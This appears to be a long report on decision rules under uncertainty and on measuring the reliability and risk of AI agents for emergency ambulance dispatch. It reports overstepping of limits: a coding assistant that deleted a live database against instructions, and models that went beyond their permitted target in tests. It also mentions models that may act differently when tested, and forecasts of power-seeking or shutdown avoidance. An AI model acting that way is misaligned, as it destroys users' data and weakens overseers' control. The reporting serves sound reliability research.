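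Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with a proposed plan rather than a decision rule. Analysts run the plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then change it. Suppose they vary both the closure probability p and the time T that the bridge route takes when the bridge is closed. The bridge is the worse route whenever p(T − 8) is more than 7. A 10% closure probability is therefore low enough to choose the bridge if T is 40 minutes, but not if it is 80. The analysts might then add a trigger to the plan, such as switching to the detour once the river reaches a certain level. The method can reveal a plan's weak points, but only along the dimensions that someone chose to vary.

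Perhaps the best reply to the critics is to look for a better option. If the dispatcher can spend two minutes phoning to find out whether the bridge is open, the trip takes 10 minutes when it is open and 17 when it is closed. The expected time at p = 10% is 10.7 minutes, the worst expected time is 12.8, the average of the worst 20% is 13.5 and the largest regret is 2. Checking first beats both routes on all four measures, even though the four rules gave conflicting answers about the bridge. The detour is still better only under the strict worst-case rule, because it takes 15 minutes at worst and checking first can take 17.

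A reversible choice has a similar benefit. Suppose the crew can see the bridge after two minutes and still turn back. A failed attempt then takes 2 + 2 + 15 = 19 minutes instead of 40, the largest regret falls from 25 to 4, and the bridge is the best choice under every rule except the worst-case rule. Designers may therefore gain more from making sure the ambulance can turn around than from debating how cautious it should be.

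Either option may be unavailable in an emergency. At p = 10%, checking is worth waiting at most 2.5 minutes, and a dispatcher may be on hold for longer than that during a blackout.

### Info-gap theory and its critics

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, uses no probabilities for the unknown quantity. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate û and a worst acceptable result r*, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before the result becomes unacceptable. The robustness of a decision d is

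max {α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≤ r* for all u in U(α, û)},

where r(d, u) is the result if the true value is u, and U(α, û) contains all values within α of the estimate. The preferred decision has the largest α.

Here u is the closure probability p and û is 10%. If the service accepts an expected time of 16 minutes, the bridge is good enough up to p = 25%, so its robustness is 15 percentage points. The detour is good enough for every p, so it is the more robust choice. If the service requires 12 minutes, the detour is too slow whatever p is, and the bridge is the more robust choice, with a robustness of 2.5 percentage points. If the service requires 11.2 minutes, which is the bridge's expected time at p = 10%, the bridge's robustness is zero.

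The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis* (2011) that it is Wald's worst-case rule "in disguise". The mathematics supports this, because info-gap chooses a decision and an α together, making α as large as possible while requiring the result to be acceptable in the worst case within α. This is a serious objection to calling the theory new, but a planner could still find this version of Wald's rule useful.

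Sniedovich's other objection matters more for emergencies. Info-gap analysis is local, which means it works outwards from the best estimate and stops at the first failure. He concludes that it is thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be far from the truth. For example, suppose roadworks block the detour and the only alternative to the bridge is a ferry. The ferry takes 16.2 minutes when the bridge is open and 12.2 when it is closed, because extra boats then run. With a limit of 16 minutes, the ferry is acceptable for every p from 5% to 100%, and the bridge only from 0% to 25%. Yet info-gap ranks the bridge as three times as robust, because the ferry's nearest failure is 5 points from the 10% estimate and the bridge's is 15. If an earthquake has made that estimate worthless, the ferry should rank higher because it is acceptable over a much wider range of p.

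Supporters value the theory mainly for the trade-off between ambition and robustness. According to a summary that Sniedovich reproduces in one of his reviews, predicted outcomes, such as the 11.2 minutes above, have no robustness to errors in the knowledge behind them. The summary also describes "innovation dilemmas", in which one option looks better but is more uncertain. A manager can learn from the trade-off that a 12-minute target leaves almost no room for error. That is useful when the estimate is roughly right, but info-gap theory provides no way to tell whether it is.

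### An outcome that nobody listed

Every rule so far needs a list of outcomes. Suppose the dispatcher now realises that the hospital might lose power, forcing the crew to take the patient elsewhere. The model didn't include that outcome, so Bayes' rule can't raise its probability.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) offers a theory of how to extend a list of possible states. In its model, a state specifies which consequence each available action would have. With two actions and two possible consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. The paper proves that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions will shift probability from the old states to the new ones while keeping the ratio between any two old states' probabilities the same.

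Before the discovery, the bridge was open with probability 90% and closed with probability 10%. If the dispatcher now gives the power failure a probability δ, the probabilities of the two old cases become 0.9(1 − δ) and 0.1(1 − δ), which are still in a ratio of nine to one. If δ is 5%, they are 85.5% and 9.5%.

The theory doesn't determine δ. As Karni and Vierø put it, it "does not predict the probability of the new events". They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine its starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the dispatcher. Suppose the detour passes a second hospital, so that a power failure means 25 minutes to treatment by the detour and 70 by the bridge. The expected times are then

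- bridge: 11.2(1 − δ) + 70δ,
- detour: 15(1 − δ) + 25δ.

The bridge is better than the detour if δ is below about 7.8% and worse if δ is above it, so the decision depends entirely on the value of δ, which the theory does not specify.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that if the results of different actions are independent, like those of separate slot machines, the probabilities of the newly discovered results are enough to determine all the others. In one of their examples, independence fails because the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Emergencies usually resemble this example, because one power cut affects both the hospital and the traffic signals on the way to it.

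In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require keeping the old ratios, because new awareness can change how someone understands the old possibilities. For instance, a dispatcher who thinks of a power failure at the hospital may also realise that the bridge is a drawbridge with an electric motor. The nine-to-one ratio between open and closed then looks far too optimistic.

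*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) presents a later model that accounts for surprises before they happen. It adds a consequence called "none of the above", with its own probability and utility (a number for how good or bad the person expects that consequence to be). The paper gives the example of an old medicine with a long record and a new one that may have side effects nobody has imagined. A patient who fears the unknown may prefer the old medicine even if the new one is more likely to work, and an optimistic patient may prefer the new one even if it is less likely to work. The model can also represent a person who expects more surprises after a discovery, or fewer.

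Software has no attitude to the unknown of its own, so its designers have to specify one. They might treat "none of the above" as a 5% chance of a 70-minute delay, but the model provides no way to check either number. The Good–Turing method could estimate the probability on ordinary days, but not after an earthquake. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A designer could therefore raise the 5% when calls arrive much faster than usual or several systems fail at once, though how far to raise it is still a judgement.

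### Planners for ambulance dispatch

Published planners for ambulance dispatch mostly address a different problem, which is that the nearest ambulance is not always the best one to send. *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023) notes that sending it doesn't necessarily minimise response times in the long run. Suppose ambulance A is 4 minutes from a call and ambulance B is 7 minutes away, but A is the only one near the city centre. If a second call comes from the centre, A could reach it in 3 minutes and B in 12. With a 50% chance of a second call, sending A to the first gives an expected total response time of 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 minutes, while sending B gives 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 minutes. Sending A is better if the chance of a second call is below one in three.

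*An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2019) presents a planner for this problem, built with data from Nashville, Tennessee. The planner uses a semi-Markov decision process, which allows the time between states to follow any distribution. This suits ambulances, because the time left on a trip depends on how long the crew has already been driving.

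An earlier method worked out the best action for every possible state in advance. That could take weeks of computing, and a change in the number of ambulances made the result obsolete. The new planner considers only the current situation:

1. A statistical model of the time between incidents generates ten possible sequences of future incidents.
2. The planner lists the ambulances that could respond almost as fast as the quickest one, usually within 1.5 times its response time.
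3. For each of these, it simulates what would happen in each sequence, using predicted traffic speeds.
4. It sends the ambulance with the lowest average cost, where response times further in the future count for less.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained the incident model on 9,345 traffic accidents from January 2016 to January 2017 and tested the planner in simulation on 1,386 accidents from the next two months. They compared it with always sending the nearest responder. To imitate a service under strain, they also reduced the number of stations from 26 to 13, 6 and 3. The last column spreads the savings over all accidents:

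| Stations | Accidents with a changed response time | Average saving for these | Average saving for all 1,386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 | 38.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 13 | 14 | 2.2 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 99 | 15.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | 34.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

With the full fleet, sending the nearest ambulance was nearly always right. The planner helped more when ambulances were scarce, which is encouraging for emergencies, but the average gain was still small. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also chose the planner settings that saved the most time for each number of stations. This makes the results look better than they would in use, unless they chose the settings using different accidents from the ones in the test.

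The averages don't show some large losses. With 13 stations, the accidents that benefited had a median gain of more than 200 seconds, but the average gain over all 14 affected accidents was only 2.2 seconds because the losses nearly cancelled the gains. Help reached one accident over 200 seconds later than it would have under the simple rule. The planner had no information on severity, so it could have delayed help to a dying patient as easily as to someone with a sprained wrist. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues called such delays unacceptable and planned to add severity later.

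They also tested the incident model on unusual demand by feeding it invented accidents, all in one part of the city. A version that updates as reports come in soon predicted more accidents there, while the predictions of a version trained once on past data barely changed. Each update usually took less than two seconds. Adapting this quickly is an advantage, but the test covered only incident prediction, not the resulting response times. The model also needs reports of some accidents in the new area before it can predict more there.

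The planner minimises expected time under its current model, so it has no protection against errors in that model. It can handle a broken-down ambulance immediately because it plans from the vehicles that are available. But if crews have to queue outside full hospitals, all ten simulated futures will contain the same mistake, and averaging over them won't reveal it.

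## How reliable are AI agents built on language models?

The ambulance planner from Nashville chooses from a short list of vehicles, but an AI agent built on a language model can take a much wider range of actions. A program called a scaffold connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a database or a messaging system. The model requests an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. During a flood, such an agent might read situation reports, look up road closures, find free hospital beds and write to ambulance crews. It might also take actions nobody wanted. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

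### Why earlier methods fit agents badly

Classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, an operational profile and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for agents. An agent can reach a correct result in an unsafe way, for example by opening patient records without permission to find a free hospital bed. It can also encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so testers have no fixed mix of demands to sample from. Its environment also keeps changing as other people update their software and data.

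Proofs have a similar problem. A shield needs a list of situations, and nobody can write that list for an agent that can send any message to anyone. Conformal certification of agents has so far covered only single questions with checkable answers.

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. Setting the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero does not fully prevent this, because computers round their results and the rounding can vary with how many other requests the server is handling.

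Finally, as with driverless cars, a new version can arrive before testers have finished testing the old one. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.7 less than five months later, in April 2026. By the rule of three, a call centre that handles 1,000 calls a day would need 300 days without a failure to show that an agent fails on no more than one call in 100,000.

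### Success many times in a row

If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and never corrects a mistake, finishes 100 steps without an error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99.9% of such tasks without an error, it could make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

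The attempts are often not independent, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks:

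| | Share of tasks with eight successes in eight attempts | Share with at least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 50% chance | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| One third always succeed, one third always fail, one third are mixed | 33.5% | 66.5% |

Both agents succeed on half of all attempts. The second is much more dependable on the tasks it can do, but it always fails a third of tasks, so retrying those will not help. An operator who can identify those tasks in advance can give them to a person.

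Dependence between steps can make an agent more or less reliable over a whole task. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat became erratic in long conversations in 2023, after which Microsoft limited their length. Short tests would have underestimated that system's error rate. Developers therefore need to test whole tasks, several times each, at the length the agent will face in use.

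### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used four dimensions from safety engineering and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money | run each task five times |
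| Robustness | tool faults; changed data formats and tool interfaces; reworded instructions | divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | calibration; discrimination; Brier score | ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | compliance with rules; severity of violations | have another language model review the record of each run |

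An agent that is right on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Their usefulness also depends on discrimination, which measures how often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

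Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on GAIA, with 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations, and on τ-bench, in which agents handle airline customers' requests. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Their overall score averaged consistency, robustness and predictability.

Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved far less than accuracy did, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. This is a serious weakness for an emergency service, because an agent that can't distinguish its failures from its successes can't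 reliably decide when to call a person.

Outcome consistency also stayed low. In a post about an earlier draft with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, put it between 30% and 75%. The formula for each task is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 100%, but four successes and one failure score only 36%.

The consistency formula gives the same score to five failures as to five successes. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores as well as one with a 90% chance, and both score better than one with a 50% chance. In the study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that weak models fail consistently. If so, a model that improves from almost always failing to succeeding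 about half the time gets a lower consistency score, which could explain some of the flat trend.

In the robustness tests, most models coped well with tool faults but did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. That matters in a disaster, when people type in a hurry and abbreviate. The good result on faults may be partly due to a mild test. The test software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the published outline of the code it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then have returned an error to the agent. A blackout that disables the hospital database for an hour would be a much harder test than these scattered errors.

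Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, and other scaffolds might give quite different results. The language model that judged safety can be wrong. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, so even an agent that succeeded on all of them every time could fail on up to 11% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence.

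Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but think that high-stakes work without supervision needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable errors stop mattering. Within that range, a dispatch centre handling 1,000 calls a day would have between one failure a day and one every 100 days, so it might reasonably want higher accuracy. In their post, they say they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they don't believe a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach 100% reliability in three years.

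### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a different measure of progress, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run by itself.

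In a note on its statistical model, METR (2026) explains how it calculates the horizon. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, with less weight per task for large groups of similar tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

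h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A published pair of 50% and 80% horizons is enough to calculate β and extend the curve to higher success rates. The first two rows below use figures from METR's GPT-5 report, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The third row comes from METR's note and a later, larger set of tasks. The last two columns are extrapolations that METR does not publish.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99%, extrapolated | 99.9%, extrapolated |
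|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 35 seconds | 3 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 29 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | just over 1 h | 10–20 seconds | under half a second |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon by a factor of about five for the first two models and more than ten for Opus 4.6. At 99.9%, the model with the longest 50% horizon has the shortest horizon. This reversal probably reflects the curve more than the models.

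METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole fit. When it replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result had become worse. By the formula above, the 99.9% horizon would rise from under half a second to about 20 seconds.

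METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, which allows for occasional failures on even the simplest task. It predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as the usual curve. But with the capped curve, no task is short enough for 99.9% success, so there is no 99.9% horizon. The data can't show which curve is right at that level. Even a perfect record on 230 independent tasks would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.3%.

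METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly. If the 2-second estimate for GPT-5 were right and the horizon doubled every four months, it would take nearly four years to reach one hour. But the trend in the 50% and 80% horizons is weak evidence of how long the 99% horizon is, which a dispatch service needs to know.

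Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate also falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). A critical post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes despite succeeding on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

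The time a task takes humans also doesn't predict its difficulty for agents equally well in every field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes benchmarks from its main analysis if the link between human time and agents' success is too weak. The link could easily be weak in emergency dispatch too. A dispatcher needs only seconds to decide whether to send a stroke patient to a hospital, whether or not its stroke unit has just closed, but an agent with outdated information will get the decision wrong if the unit has closed.

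### Newer models

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The update appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Citing another news report, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

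The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters in emergencies, when there may be no automatic way to check whether a decision was right.

Results from real work also look less impressive than the benchmark trend. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's own data, that the company's 80% horizon on internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These tasks are messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and an automatic check. Emergency work is at least as messy, so Naam's comparison is probably more relevant, although it too uses a success rate of 80% rather than 99.9%.

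### Forecasting rare behaviour

An ordinary test counts failures, so it provides little information until a failure happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each test query's "elicitation probability", which is the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by repeating the query many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to words.

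The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than were tested. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the worst 1% of queries cause the behaviour at least once in 10,000 tries, and the worst 0.1% at least once in 100. Then −ln Q has fallen from 9.2 to 4.6, so it halves with each tenfold increase. Halving it is the same as taking the square root of the probability:

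| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing wrong. According to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that triggers the behaviour about a third of the time.

Small chances of failure can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

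Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

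The average error, though, was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points. Such forecasts may be accurate enough for deciding which risks to investigate, but not for certifying a failure rate of one in 100,000.

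Jones and colleagues also looked at misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The model answered multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, and the forecasts of the worst case were off by about five percentage points on average. They caution that choosing an answer from a list may not reflect how a model behaves when it can act freely. An agent's failure may also depend on a long series of actions, and repeating such a series hundreds of times takes much more computing than repeating a single answer.

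The main assumption is that the test queries and the queries in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, by up to a factor of 1,000. They suggest sampling test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt. A forecast from ordinary emergency calls would therefore not cover an earthquake, because calls of a kind missing from the sample need not lie on the same curve as the ten worst ordinary calls.

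### Tests and real use

A model that can tell tests from real use may behave systematically differently in the two, which would break exchangeability. In 2026 some evaluations also reached real systems because the test environments were less isolated than the testers had assumed.

After one such incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement on this test. But even zero violations in 100 independent runs, for example, would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 3%, and that bound would apply to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in the test.

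## Can the risk of a whole system be given a credible number?

How likely people are to get hurt depends on how often an agent oversteps its limits, but also on the safeguards around it, the staff who watch it and whatever else goes wrong at the time. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the space and nuclear industries, combines all of these into an estimate for the whole system.

### From hazards to a number

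An assessment usually has six steps:

1. List the hazards, meaning the events that could start an accident.
2. For each hazard, draw an event tree. It starts with the hazard and splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works.
3. For each safeguard, draw a fault tree, which works backwards from its failure to the smaller faults that could cause it.
4. Give each fault a probability, using records, tests or expert judgement.
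5. Multiply the probabilities along each path of the event tree, and add up the paths that end in the same harm.
6. Repeat the calculation with many plausible values for the inputs, and report the spread of the results.

Suppose an emergency dispatch centre runs on AI software and loses mains power twice a year. A generator should then start. If it doesn't, a standby copy of the software in another building should take over, and if that also fails, staff dispatch ambulances by radio. The generator and the standby copy each fail one time in 1,000 when needed, and the staff fail to keep up one time in ten.

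The generator's figure comes from a fault tree. The generator doesn't start if its battery is flat (probability 0.0005), if its switch jams (0.0002) or if it has no fuel. It has no fuel only if the tank is empty (0.01) and a delivery is late (0.03), so the analyst multiplies these two and gets 0.0003. Any one of the three faults is enough to stop the generator, so she adds them, which gives 0.001. (Adding slightly overcounts the cases with two faults at once.)

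The event tree has four paths:

| Generator | Standby copy | Staff on the radio | Result | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | not needed | no interruption | 1.998 |
| fails | works | not needed | short interruption | 0.002 |
| fails | fails | keep up | slow dispatch | 0.0000018 |
| fails | fails | fall behind | calls go unanswered | 0.0000002 |

By this calculation, calls go unanswered once in 5 million years. That figure is not credible, because the table multiplies the failure probabilities of the two backups as if they failed independently.

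### Failures with a common cause

An earthquake could damage both buildings, and a maintenance firm could make the same mistake at both sites. The simplest correction, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, assumes that a share β of each backup's failures comes from causes that disable both. If each backup fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1 in 1,000 and β = 10%, the chance that both backups fail is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the figure for independent backups. Almost all of that comes from common causes, since coincidences contribute less than 1 in a million. Calls go unanswered once in 50,000 years instead of once in 5 million. A third backup exposed to the same common causes would barely help, although a calculation that assumed independence would show the risk falling by another factor of 1,000.

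The result depends almost entirely on β, which analysts usually estimate from records of past failures. If β could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, an honest report would give the chance that both backups fail as a range, from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 3,300.

Novel conditions raise β because they affect everything at once. Suppose one power cut in 1,000 comes with an earthquake. During an earthquake, each backup fails half the time, and both fail a quarter of the time. Otherwise, each backup fails once in 2,000 demands. Averaged over all power cuts, each backup still fails about once in 1,000, but both fail together about once in 4,000, nearly always during an earthquake. An engineer with records only from ordinary power cuts would have seen two excellent backups that never failed together.

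The problem is worse in software, because two copies of the same model that receive the same input will make nearly the same mistakes, so β is close to 100%. Developing the programs separately helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The San Francisco blackout caused a broadly similar common-cause failure when it disabled several of Waymo's fallbacks together.

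### The nuclear record

Nuclear power offers the longest record for checking such assessments. In 1975 a team under MIT professor Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study for the US government. It used event and fault trees to analyse two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

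The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, the group reported that the method was sound and a real advance. But the group said it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

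The accident began when a valve stuck open. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had warned that small leaks and human errors were more likely to melt a core than the rupture of a large pipe, which had preoccupied regulators. So its ranking of dangers was useful, even though its overall risk estimate was doubtful.

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At one core melt in 20,000 years, they should have had 0.7. Cores had in fact melted in five large power reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Whether that refutes the estimate depends on how one counts:

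| What counts | Number | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 5 | 1 in 2,900 years | 0.1% |
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,800 years | 4% |
| Accidents without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,250 years | 16% |

Critics of the nuclear industry usually count damaged reactors. Johannes Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry did this in 2012 and got one major accident in about 3,600 reactor-years, leaving out Three Mile Island because it released little radiation. Some critics also count partial melts in early and experimental reactors. Defenders of the risk estimates reply that the study behind them covered only American reactors, that no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design, and that plants have become safer since 1979.

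The last column assumes that the events were independent, but a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the first row is not a fair test. Counting accidents is a better test. It suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too optimistic for the world as a whole, though three accidents are not overwhelming evidence. Counting reactors still makes sense for estimating future harm, since each one that melts can release radiation.

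Fukushima also shows how a common cause can defeat a set of backups. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then left it with only one working emergency generator. An assessment limited to faults inside the plant would have made having several generators look very safe.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a careful assessment can leave out a tsunami, use a bad model or contain an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this possibility can matter more than the number the assessment produces. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

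P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

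The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dose error, even though lives depend on the calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately for such flaws.

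For a moderate risk, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the report's figure is one in a billion, there is very little room below it, so almost any error would mean the true risk is higher. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, because an extra one in a million makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10%.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the report offers no help in estimating it. Physicists faced this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that such a small number has little meaning, because the chance that it is wrong must be far larger.

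As a remedy, Ord and colleagues propose adding another, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This is the same calculation as for the two backups, with the same weakness. If 10% of flaws affect both arguments, for example because both teams of analysts overlooked tsunamis, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000.

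### Risk models for AI

Fault trees suit machines made of parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can break a neural network down into such parts. Developers also keep changing the models, and a capable AI system may fail in ways that no tree includes. The paper compares assessing AI risk to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation.

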